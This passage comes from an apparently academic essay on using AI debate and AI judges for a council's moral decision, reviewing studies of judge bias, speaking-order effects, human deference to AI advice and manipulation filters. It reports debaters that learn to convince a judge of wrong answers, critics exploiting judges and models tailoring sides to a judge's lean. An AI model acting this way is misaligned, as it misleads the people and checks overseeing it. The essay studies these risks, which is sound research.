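Changing the debaters altered how often a judge declared a tie by at most 7 percentage points. For any given set of debaters, switching from the judge that declared the fewest ties to the one that declared the most raised the rate by 52 to 56 points. Radharapu and colleagues concluded that a model's stance as a judge is probably built in, however persuasive the debaters are.

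The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The tie rate measures how often a judge declares a draw, and a judge that never declares one might still choose each side equally often. The debaters also appear to have been evenly matched every time, because one model argued both sides. Replacing two weak debaters with two strong ones leaves the difference in quality between them about the same, so even a judge that decided only on quality might not change its verdicts. A better test would put a strong debater against a weak one and record which side won.

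Another result in the same paper is more worrying for the council. Models often gave a neutral answer when asked a question directly and offered neutrality as an option. On moral dilemmas, all five models produced a smaller share of neutral outcomes after debates, by between 3 and 67 points. So the council could ask its judge which settlement is better, hear that both views are defensible, and wrongly conclude that the judge favours neither side. Radharapu and colleagues also found that the judges often reasoned like utilitarians in moral dilemmas, for example by preferring to save more lives. This might help A, who adds up welfare.

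### Agreeing about the arguments but not the winner

All five models date from around 2024. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and much larger test that recorded which side won. They gave 21 AI judges 50,013 pairs of answers to the same requests. Each judge chose the better answer overall and also compared the two answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy.

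The judges often agreed about the answers' individual qualities but chose different winners. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. This figure excludes two judges that were badly affected by the order of the answers. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two plans for exercising at home. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful.

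To find out how each judge reached its overall choices, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula with the same structure as the one above, but with a separate weight for each quality. Each judge's weights were similar in both halves of the data, but they differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Its successor, Gemma-4-31B, gave following instructions more weight than correctness.

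This is close to what the relocation argument predicts. Two AI judges could agree that A calculated more carefully and that B described the settlers' lives better, then choose different winners because they weighed those qualities differently. But the test used ordinary chatbot answers, not moral debates. Different weights also don't explain every disagreement, because the judges disagreed about some important qualities themselves. When they chose different winners, they agreed about which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

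Seven human judges showed the same pattern. On 21 cases that had divided the models, pairs of people agreed 92.8% of the time about individual qualities but only 57.6% of the time about the winner. But an AI judge is easier to adjust than a person. Cao and colleagues calculated new weights from examples labelled with the preferred answer, without changing the judges themselves. On average, the judges' agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. In three datasets that the researchers examined more closely, a few hundred examples gave most of the improvement.

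The council could use this method to bring a judge closer to its own standards. A landowner able to replace the labels could use it to favour the design that needed more land. The other side might then win, even if A and B gave the same speeches as before and the judge identified the same strengths in each.

### A judge that keeps choosing the same side

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge their debates on mostly moral questions, which are much closer to the council's. One was whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover, knowing they will have to pay for the supplies themselves.

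The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question in debates where both advisers wrote their speeches at the same time. Its verdicts on a question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed, swapped sides and appeared in different orders. If this figure is the share of verdicts won by the more successful side, a judge that tossed a coin would have scored about 58%. Agreement was 85.9% when the advisers spoke in turn and 77.7% when the judge heard only one adviser.

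Carro and colleagues think that the judge's prior beliefs contributed substantially to the consistency in the simultaneous debates. If those beliefs explained all of it, the judge's lean on a typical question would be about 1.7 in one direction or the other, twice the lean in the example. But the researchers measured the debaters' prior beliefs, not the judge's. Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. On those questions, a fair judge would also keep choosing the same side, because it has the better arguments.

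The debaters still affected the outcome. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, even though the researchers balanced which side each model defended. So this judge responded to something in the speeches, whether better reasoning or only better rhetoric.

When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second, clearly so in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word, so the format, rather than the judge, may explain part of the advantage. Other judges are also sensitive to order, to varying degrees. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that whether the correct adviser spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than a smaller model's. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the more accurate of eight AI judges were less affected by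 order. Even so, one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers.

Whoever sets the speaking order can therefore steer a debate without changing the judge's training. Running the debate in both orders guards against this, but not against a judge's lean towards the total view.

A judge's lean may influence the advisers before the judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge.

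The council assigns A and B their sides, so neither can switch. But B could adapt to a judge known to favour the total view. It might win by arguing that the small settlement would produce more welfare over several generations, without defending the threshold view's claim that adding a barely tolerable life doesn't make the world better. The council would then have heard two arguments based on the total view and might not realise that no one had defended the threshold view.

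### When advisers train against the judge

Advisers may learn much more about a judge if developers use its verdicts to train them. Kenton and colleagues tested such training with a fixed AI judge. They trained a comparison model alone, rewarding it whenever the judge accepted its solution to a mathematics problem. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, so it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers.

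When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% for the model that trained alone and 77% for a model that the researchers trained with the correct answers. Accuracy then held up as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

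This is good evidence that an AI judge can be useful even if it is less capable than the advisers. But Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. In early trials with no length limit, the critic eventually won almost every debate by exploiting the judge. Limiting how much the critic could write fixed this but left it less room to explain subtle mistakes. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues in which exploitation got worse during debate training on easier problems, even as accuracy rose.

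In the formula, exploitation makes an argument's quality look higher to the judge than it is. A judge with no lean could therefore still reward bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues warn that judging values may differ from judging mathematics, because a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from mere persuasion or flattery when there is no objective answer.

Their experiments also show how strongly a judge can shape the advisers. In some runs, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, but it learned to solve the problems anyway because the judge mostly rewarded correct solutions. In others, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because attacks earned rewards. It is reassuring when rewards override a bad instruction in mathematics, but if the judge of a moral debate leaned towards the total view, its rewards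 could override a developer's instruction to treat both views fairly.

### Human judges lean too

Human judges have leanings too, and they also respond to things that have nothing to do with the merits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A councillor learned how much weight to give each moral consideration from her parents, her friends and whatever she happened to read, and she didn't choose most of those weights either.

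So the relocation argument shows that a council with an AI judge still depends on someone's model weights, and that a widely used AI judge makes many councils depend on the same weights. It can't show that a human judge is fairer than an AI one.

If the right verdict is the one the councillors would accept on reflection, it also matters whose weights are used, because a councillor starts with some of the values the verdict should reflect and an AI judge may not. If moral realism is true, a councillor doesn't have this advantage.

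### Checking one judge instead of many advisers

A biased AI judge can still steer a council less than a single adviser would. Suppose the council would otherwise follow one adviser that always recommends the large settlement. A judge with a lean of 0.85 would choose the large settlement in only 70% of evenly matched debates, and the councillors would also have heard B's case. If thousands of councils used the same judge, researchers could examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine every adviser.

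Testers might stage 100 debates in which both sides argue equally well. A judge with no lean would usually choose A between 40 and 60 times, while a judge with a lean of 0.85 toward A would choose A about 70 times. A lean of 0.2 would be harder to detect because it would produce only about 55 wins for A.

It is hard to know whether both sides argued equally well. If A's position is better supported, a fair judge might also choose A 70 times out of 100. The researchers could cancel out any difference in the advisers' skill by making them swap sides. This wouldn't cancel out a difference in the strength of the positions, which nobody can measure without taking a view on the question the council is debating.

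Researchers can avoid this difficulty when they know a particular detail should make no difference. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used an AI judge to look for unequal treatment of countries in language models' answers about international conflicts. To check whether the judge favoured some countries, the researchers hid the countries' names, added a second judge and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly. Researchers couldn't hide population sizes to check whether the settlement judge favours larger populations, because the judge needs to know how many people would live in each design to compare the two.

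An audit is also useful only if the judge behaves the same way afterwards. The stable weights that Cao and colleagues found are encouraging, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges applied different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. Writing out criteria first made them considerably more consistent. So the council would have to audit the judge with the same instructions and in the same language as in the real debate.

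A fixed judge is easier to audit but also easier to exploit, since advisers can keep practising against it. Developers could replace the judge regularly to make this harder, though each replacement would need its own audit. They could also keep the judge secret from the advisers' developers, but then residents couldn't examine it either.

### A judge from another developer

The council could remove one known source of bias by choosing a judge from a company with no connection to A or B. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites research showing that AI judges can favour answers from related models, and warns against treating agreement between a judge and the model it assesses as independent confirmation. If A and B ran on different models, a judge related to A's model could favour A for reasons that had nothing to do with population ethics.

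Judges from different developers can still favor the same moral values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers differed systematically in how much weight they gave to various moral values. But compared with people, most of the models gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and sanctity. An argument about the council's loyalty to current residents might therefore do badly with most available judges.

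Agreement between the judges wouldn't rule this out. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which measures the political views of language models, assumed that every AI judge has a political lean. It used three judges from different developers, one from the left, one from the right and one from near the centre of the models tested. The judges agreed closely, but they gave a text meant to be balanced an average score of +15.5, on a scale where a left-wing text scored about +50 and a right-wing text about −62. Either the text wasn't quite balanced or all three judges were off centre in the same direction, and their agreement can't show which.

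Whoever chooses the judge's developer can also choose its lean. Suppose three judges have leans of 0.85, 0.4 and −0.2. A councillor who supports A would propose the first, and could defend the choice by saying that the judge is independent of both advisers. If the council drew lots instead, A would win an evenly matched debate about 58% of the time, compared with 70% before the most favourable judge. Drawing lots would reduce the bias and stop anyone from picking a judge to suit their side, but it wouldn't remove a lean that all the available judges shared. The council could also have several judges vote, though their mistakes may be correlated.

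### Who judges the judge

If the council doubds the AI judge, it could ask another AI system whether the verdict was fair. But this auditor needs its own view of how much weight the repugnant conclusion deserves to decide whether the judge gave it too much. That view also came from training, so the council has the same reason to check the auditor, and then to check whatever checks the auditor.

Despite the regress, an auditor can still catch factual mistakes and overlooked replies, which people can confirm by reading the transcript. A chain of auditors might also reduce a moral lean. If each one halved the lean left by the last, a lean of 0.85 would fall to about 0.2 after two audits, and A's chance in an evenly matched debate would fall from 70% to 55%. But nobody could confirm that the lean was shrinking without an independent measure of the merits, because auditors who all shared the judge's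 lean would each report that the verdict was fair.

Human judges face a regress too, since someone could always ask who checked the councillors. Legal systems end theirs by giving one court the last word, even though it can make mistakes, and on Estlund's argument a council could have the last word in the same way. An AI system with the last word would need a claim to authority that doesn't rest on its accuracy, because doubts about its accuracy started the regress.

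The council could instead set the disputed weights itself and tell the AI judge to apply them, which would end the regress. Instructions alone might not be enough, though. When Cao and colleagues gave judges a list of criteria, one judge's choices moved closer to the intended standard while the weights it applied moved further from it. The council would have to check how the judge applied the council's standard, but it could do that without asking another system what the standard should be.

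In the settlement debate, this would leave the judge with little to decide. If the councillors voted for B's threshold of 5, the small settlement would win. The judge could check the forecasts and the arithmetic, but the councillors would already have decided the moral question A and B were debating.

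## How well human judges decide, and how they can be steered

The outcome depends on how well the councillors weigh arguments, whether they judge the whole debate or only decide how much each moral consideration counts. Researchers have tested human judges mainly on factual questions, because those have known answers. People answer more accurately after hearing two opposed advisers, but they also respond to tricks of presentation and to advice given without reasons.

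### What people learn from a debate

For their 2026 study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each question paired a true statement with a false one. One was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it paid for research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

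The human judges weren't experts. Each chose a statement, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, read one debate and then answered again. The researchers also asked them about the wider subject, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it. This let them count the people a debate misled as well as those it corrected.

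The study analysed decisions from 507 people but split them among five experiments. Two involved group discussion, and the other three had between 80 and 92 judges each.

| What the judge saw | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser (consultancy), then the same question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

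Only the first of these changes was statistically significant, with 19 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. After consultancies, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. So a councillor who feels sure after talking to one adviser shouldn't treat that as evidence that she is right.

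Irving and Askell suggested that debate might help judges above some level of ability and mislead those below it. The human judges seem to have been above that level for these questions. Even people who started with the wrong idea about the whole subject improved from 20% to 44% correct, though this group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

Estlund thinks a way of deciding needs to do better than a coin toss, so improvement alone isn't enough. The 92 judges don't quite show that it does, because they were right 57.6% of the time and, with a group that size, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48% to 68%. The evidence is stronger when the researchers pool these judges with others who read a debate before a group discussion, since 61.3% of the combined group were right. People who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only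 about a quarter of the judges were that confident. The starting point was probably low because the researchers had designed the false statements to sound plausible.

The related questions tested whether judges had learned anything beyond the answer itself. Someone might read the debate about American policy in the 1970s and then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. Hills thinks that understanding a moral conclusion requires a similar ability, to apply the reasons for it to a similar case. Judges finished with nearly the same accuracy on both kinds of question, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the true difference could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

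### AI judges start ahead

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges and showed them each debate in both orders. The table covers six of the models, before anyone instructed them to hold particular beliefs.

| AI judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
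| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges, but five of the six AI judges still did far better than the people after the debates.

Both comparisons are misleading on their own, because the AI judges had probably seen many of the facts in training. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 percentage points, while one that starts at 41% can gain 59. After the debates, GPT-5.2 made 37% fewer mistakes and people made 28% fewer, but Claude Sonnet 4 made 43% more.

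High final accuracy doesn't show that an AI judge is good at weighing arguments either. A judge that has already learned that the United States banned supersonic flights can pick the winner without using the advisers' arguments. This matters for the council because an AI judge may have learned a lot about water supplies and housing, but it can't have memorised whether a life at welfare 1 makes the world better.

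To remove the head start, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to adopt either a true or a false belief about the wider subject. Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs began with 13.1% of its answers correct and ended with 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but people with false beliefs had improved from 20% to 44%. This difference may not mean that people are more open to correction, because the instructions told each model both to answer authentically from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, whereas the people actually believed what they said.

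### A subject people already disagree about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested claims about COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about than mirror life or exascale computing. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether particular claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the advisers, who could cite scientific sources, and the judges could question them after each round.

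Over 448 debates, human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. Over 448 consultancies, in which a lone adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Correct advisers had some advantage even without an opponent, since they persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong. But a council with one adviser can't tell whether the adviser is correcting or misleading it.

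Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges in consultancies did worse on average than if they had given that answer every time.

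The AI judges in this study were mostly versions of GPT-4o. The researchers gave some of them a persona based on a human participant's age, politics, education and views on COVID-19. These judges were correct after 78.5% of debates when the advisers knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Without a persona, GPT-4o was correct after 69.8%. It isn't clear why the personas helped.

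These results partly agree with those of Carro and colleagues when we compare the same measure. The 78.5% figure is accuracy after a debate, and AI judges often finish ahead of people on that measure in both studies. But the studies disagree about whether an AI judge gains more from debate than from consultancy. All the AI judges in the COVID-19 study were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such advantage on Carro and colleagues' questions.

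The most likely explanation is that advisers in the COVID-19 study could quote documents that the judge hadn't seen, while Carro and colleagues gave their advisers no such documents. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to change an existing belief. Earlier reading-comprehension experiments showed a similar pattern. Very short debates helped little, but debate clearly helped when advisers could read a story that the judge couldn't.

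How the researchers induced beliefs probably mattered too. A persona sceptical of vaccines can still judge a claim about cloth masks on the evidence. But a model told that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft has to abandon that belief to accept that the United States banned supersonic flights.

The persona judges' results also bear on the earlier proposal that an AI judge might predict what a councillor would conclude. Given the same debate, the persona judge agreed with the person it was modelled on 66.1% of the time. Two judges who were right about 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time anyway. The AI judge was more accurate than the person but did not imitate them closely. Knowing a councillor's age, politics and general opinions may not be enough to judge a moral question on her behalf, since a verdict might be right for one councillor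 and wrong for another.

### Winning by presentation

In these experiments the advisers mostly relied on evidence. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University instead gave one side an unfair style of argument. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one AI adviser accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. Then they rewrote one side's speeches with one of four techniques:

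- anchoring, which puts favourable information where it will colour everything that follows
- fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the other side's case
- jargon that sounds professional but adds nothing
- greater length

The researchers varied whether the side accusing the culprit or the other side used the technique, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

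The techniques moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own, since only a fraction of the judges saw each one. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the techniques work as a group, but little about which ones to worry about.

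If B used these rhetorical techniques in 1,000 evenly matched settlement debates before human judges, B would win about 586 instead of 500. In the formula for an AI judge's lean, that corresponds to a lean of about 0.35, less than half the 0.85 in the earlier example. Unlike an AI judge's lean, which always favours the same position, rhetorical techniques can be learned by any adviser. If A and B both used them, the effects might cancel out, but the council would hear a worse debate.

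The design probably exaggerates the effect in some ways. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never answered the manipulated version or pointed out a fallacy in it. The main purpose of a debate is to give someone a reason to do that. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that reason rather than the length. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI models.

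In another way the experiment may understate the danger, because the researchers wrote the techniques into the instructions and used the same speeches on everyone. An adviser trained against human judges could learn what works best, and one with information about a particular councillor could tailor its speeches to her.

After giving their verdicts, only 30% of the judges correctly identified the side that had used a technique, and only 11% named the technique. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the technique may have protected them, or they may have been readier to call an argument biased because they had just rejected it.

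In the same study, people were right more often when the correct side spoke first, but this result also calls for some caution. The researchers kept the speaking order fixed within each story, so the side accusing the real culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where it went first were easier, judges would have done better on them in either order.

### Taking advice without the reasons

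An adviser may not even need special techniques to steer a judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In written conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI systems shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI systems were also more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters.

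These persuaders had no opponent, and changing someone's attitude isn't the same as misleading them. If A and B are equally persuasive, much of their influence may cancel out. The result is more worrying when an AI judge explains its verdict to the council, because nobody argues against the judge.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports experiments on whether people weigh an AI system's reasons or simply defer to it. Landes had earlier helped develop the distinction between authority machines and inspiration machines. The experiments used everyday dilemmas in which someone could act selfishly or generously. For example, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that a stranger online would pay $300.

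In the first experiment, 189 people read either selfish or generous advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the stated source made no detectable difference to how far the advice moved them.

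In the second, 490 people first asked an AI system about problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had told the system to give useless answers. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this adviser much worse. But when it then gave sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma, the researchers found no evidence that its earlier bad advice made people less likely to follow it.

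In the third experiment, all 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option, but the reasons given for it varied. One group also read plausible reasons, another read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, including a prediction from fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation without reasons moved people about seven points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons had no detectable further effect. The absurd reasons moved people about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it.

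This may be a little too pessimistic about the participants. The reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, which is obvious from the description, so people who read the restatement might have thought about the money again and supplied the reason themselves. The dilemmas were also minor, and people may take more care over a settlement. But the result fits the second experiment well, and the researchers cite separate work on a life-and-death dilemma where adding a justification also didn't make advice more persuasive.

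It also matters if an AI judge gives a verdict that the council may overrule. Councillors would probably notice if the judge's reasoning was absurd. If the reasoning was merely mediocre, hearing that B had won might sway several of them, even though each believed she was making up her own mind. The council would then catch fewer of the judge's mistakes than it appears to.

A debate makes this kind of deference harder, because A and B recommend different settlements. But a councillor might still defer to whichever adviser sounds more competent. The experiments on moral advice used only one adviser at a time, so they can't show how much an opponent would help.

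### Values outside familiar territory

Advisers that don't try to persuade may also be a danger. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai asks how to keep "aligned" AI systems, which try to do what people want, from corrupting human values by accident.

Dai's argument starts from how machine-learning systems fail. An image classifier that reliably recognises cats may misidentify one after someone changes a few pixels in the image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The classifier may also fail on photographs unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as distributional shift. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems, and thinks even an aligned AI system could trigger them.

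The settlement debate shows how this might happen. A councillor's feelings about crowding and hardship come from places she knows, with populations she can roughly picture, so they may be a poor guide to a million lives with a welfare of exactly 1. She may recoil from the large settlement if B describes one cramped kitchen in detail, but favour it if A describes a child who is glad to be alive and asks her to multiply that by a million. Both advisers could be honest, and she might have no settled view for them to uncover.

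If a councillor would endorse the large settlement after hearing A, perhaps that is what she values, and she isn't mistaken by her own standard. Someone who shares Dai's worry can answer that a reaction is closer to noise than to a conviction if it depends on which vivid description she heard last. We don't usually treat what a person would agree to when exhausted or frightened as her real view, even if she means it at the time.

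People also have some protection that an image classifier lacks, because they can reason explicitly, notice when their feelings and principles conflict, and stop. A councillor who wants to reject every premise of A's argument and its conclusion, but has no objection to any of them, can at least recognise that she is confused. This ability has worked well enough to let people reason about many things their ancestors never met. But it fails when feelings and reasoning are both wrong in the same way, as when someone constructs arguments for what she already wants. It also may not protect people against an adviser that can search through far more arguments than any human opponent could.

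An aligned system would presumably try not to corrupt anyone, since most people don't want to be corrupted. But if it is unsure what the councillors value, it may not know how to ask them, because its wording and examples can shape their answers. A very cautious system might end up unable to advise them at all. Councillors who are open to argument are also harder to protect. A councillor who is certain of her views can tell her AI system to block messages that might change them, but one who wants to keep learning can't do that without giving up the chance to learn.

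A well-meaning AI system could also reach the wrong moral conclusion and argue for it so persuasively that people make a decision they can't reverse. Suppose a developer wants to improve its model's moral philosophy, so it has the model write arguments, pays professional philosophers to rate them, and trains the model on the ratings. The ratings measure what convinces philosophers, and nobody has a separate measure of what is correct. As training continues, the model gets better at convincing them, including when it is wrong.

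Ideally, a system would be more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Developers could train for this by penalising a model whenever it convinced someone of a provably false claim, hoping it would become less convincing about false claims in general. But the model might learn to hold back only on subjects where somebody can check. Formal proof solves only part of the problem. A logician can prove that A's rule leads to the repugnant conclusion, but no proof can establish how bad that is without a moral premise that B could reject.

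Appointing an AI judge wouldn't avoid this problem, because its developer would need a way to tell whether its moral verdicts were good. If the developer again asked people which verdicts they found convincing, the judge would learn to give convincing verdicts, whether or not they were good. Persuasive arguments could still influence it through the people it learned from. Two opposed advisers give the council a better chance of judging well, unless both learned the same mistake.

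### From factual questions to moral ones

The evidence that people can be steered carries over to moral questions better than the evidence that they judge accurately. Researchers need an answer key to measure accuracy, but they can measure steering by comparing what people conclude with and without the influence, as Landes and colleagues did with moral dilemmas. Carro and colleagues deferred questions without clear answers to a separate study with different measures.

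Part of the benefit should still carry over, because moral disputes contain factual ones. If debate works by supplying information, then A and B can help councillors by correcting each other about rents, water and life in the large settlement. This may help a lot, since a councillor might oppose the large settlement only because she is wrong about how people there would live. Once everyone agrees about the facts, the advisers have no more information to supply about whether a settler at welfare 4 makes the world better. They can still offer comparisons and counterexamples, but no experiment has measured how much these improve a judge's decisions.

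In the detective stories, judges who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts had named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may be more likely to mention physical evidence. But it suggests that people resist a persuasive story best when they can check it against solid evidence. The council has little evidence of that kind for checking a claim about the value of a barely good life.

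Confidence may also be a worse guide on the settlement question than on the science questions. On the science questions, people who were surer after a debate were more often right, so a council could sensibly give more weight to its confident members. But a councillor might be confident about the settlement because she has understood both arguments, or because she has always felt that way. The consultancy results show that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy.

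The AI judges' better record on factual questions doesn't simply carry over to moral debates. Much of it probably came from recalling answers in their training data. Recall alone can't explain the lead of the persona judges in the COVID-19 study, because GPT-4o did no better than people until the researchers gave it a persona. But those judges, too, were assessing claims that scientists had checked.

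Researchers could test whether human or AI judges are easier to steer on moral questions without deciding which adviser is right. They could write two versions of a settlement debate with the same reasons, one in plain language and one with jargon on one side, let the opponent respond in each, and measure how far each judge's verdict moved between them. They would also have to check that each judge's verdict changed when they removed a good reason from one side, because otherwise a judge that ignored both advisers would get a perfect score.

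## Dividing the judging between people and AI systems

People and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes when they judge debates, so the council might do better to combine them than to choose one. An AI system could assist a human judge, or it could judge first and people could hear appeals. The council could also replace its single judge with a panel of people, or with several AI judges that have to agree. All of these arrangements make some kinds of steering harder, but they take time or money, and someone can still influence the outcome.

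### An assistant for a human judge

When advisers used unfair techniques in the detective-story debates, few judges could tell which side had used them. An AI assistant could help a councillor spot these techniques by pointing out that B misquoted the water forecast or that A never answered a question. She can check either claim in the transcript, so she doesn't have to trust the assistant's moral views.

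A checklist is a simpler aid. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they pick a winner. Similar checklists have made different judges' decisions more alike, but judges can agree more without becoming more accurate. If the list has a line for evidence but none for promises to current residents, whoever wrote it may lead all five councillors to neglect the promises.

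### Telling manipulation from moral argument

A more ambitious assistant would warn the councillor when someone was trying to manipulate her. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate in 2018, has imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages before he does and tell him what effect they are meant to have. Wei Dai raised the case of an attacker who tells an AI system to talk to Christiano for as long as it takes to convert him to some moral theory, without alerting his filter. Dai asked how the filter would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about what is right.

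Dai tentatively suggested that the filter could learn what a person would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people naturally change their minds, so the filter would have to predict that too. If someone had a new moral idea, her own assistant might tell her that mentioning it would lead other people's filters to flag her. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people thought. And if the filters were bad, anyone who tried to improve them might look like another attacker.

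Christiano said he meant that the assistant would examine the effect of a message, not guess whether the sender was malicious. He thought it takes about as much skill to recognise a manipulative message as to write one. If an attacker drafts many messages and sends the most persuasive, an equally capable assistant can predict that message's effect and allow for it. Suppose the assistant has to estimate what a councillor would conclude after ideal deliberation. If it can predict that a message will push her towards the total view, it can treat her agreement afterwards as weaker evidence of what she would conclude.

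This is harder when every message looks ordinary. Suppose each reply A might give would move a councillor by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point on a 100-point scale. If the effects add up, twenty ordinary replies would usually move her by less than nine points in either direction. If A instead drafts ten replies each time and uses the one that moves her furthest towards the large settlement, she would move about 1.5 points per reply, or about 31 points over twenty replies. Yet any one of those replies could have come up in a normal conversation.

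Christiano expected an assistant to notice such a pattern after a few replies. But to call the pattern suspicious, the assistant has to assume that an honest discussion wouldn't also have moved her steadily towards the large settlement, as it might if A had the better case. Christiano acknowledged this difficulty. The assistant hasn't seen the drafts the attacker discarded, so it may be unable to tell manipulation from good reasons that happen to point the same way. He also said that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation for it to use. In the future he was describing, people would put off most moral deliberation until rapid technological change was over, but a council with a settlement to build can't wait that long.

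The assistant can't flag a departure from good moral deliberation without a view of what good deliberation is, and that view is itself a moral judgement. Suppose A asks a councillor to picture one child who is glad to be alive and then to multiply by a million. Someone who holds the total view would call this a correction, because people can't feel the difference between one life and a million. Someone who holds B's view would call it a trick, because a million lives below the threshold still add nothing. The assistant therefore favours one adviser whether or not it flags the passage.

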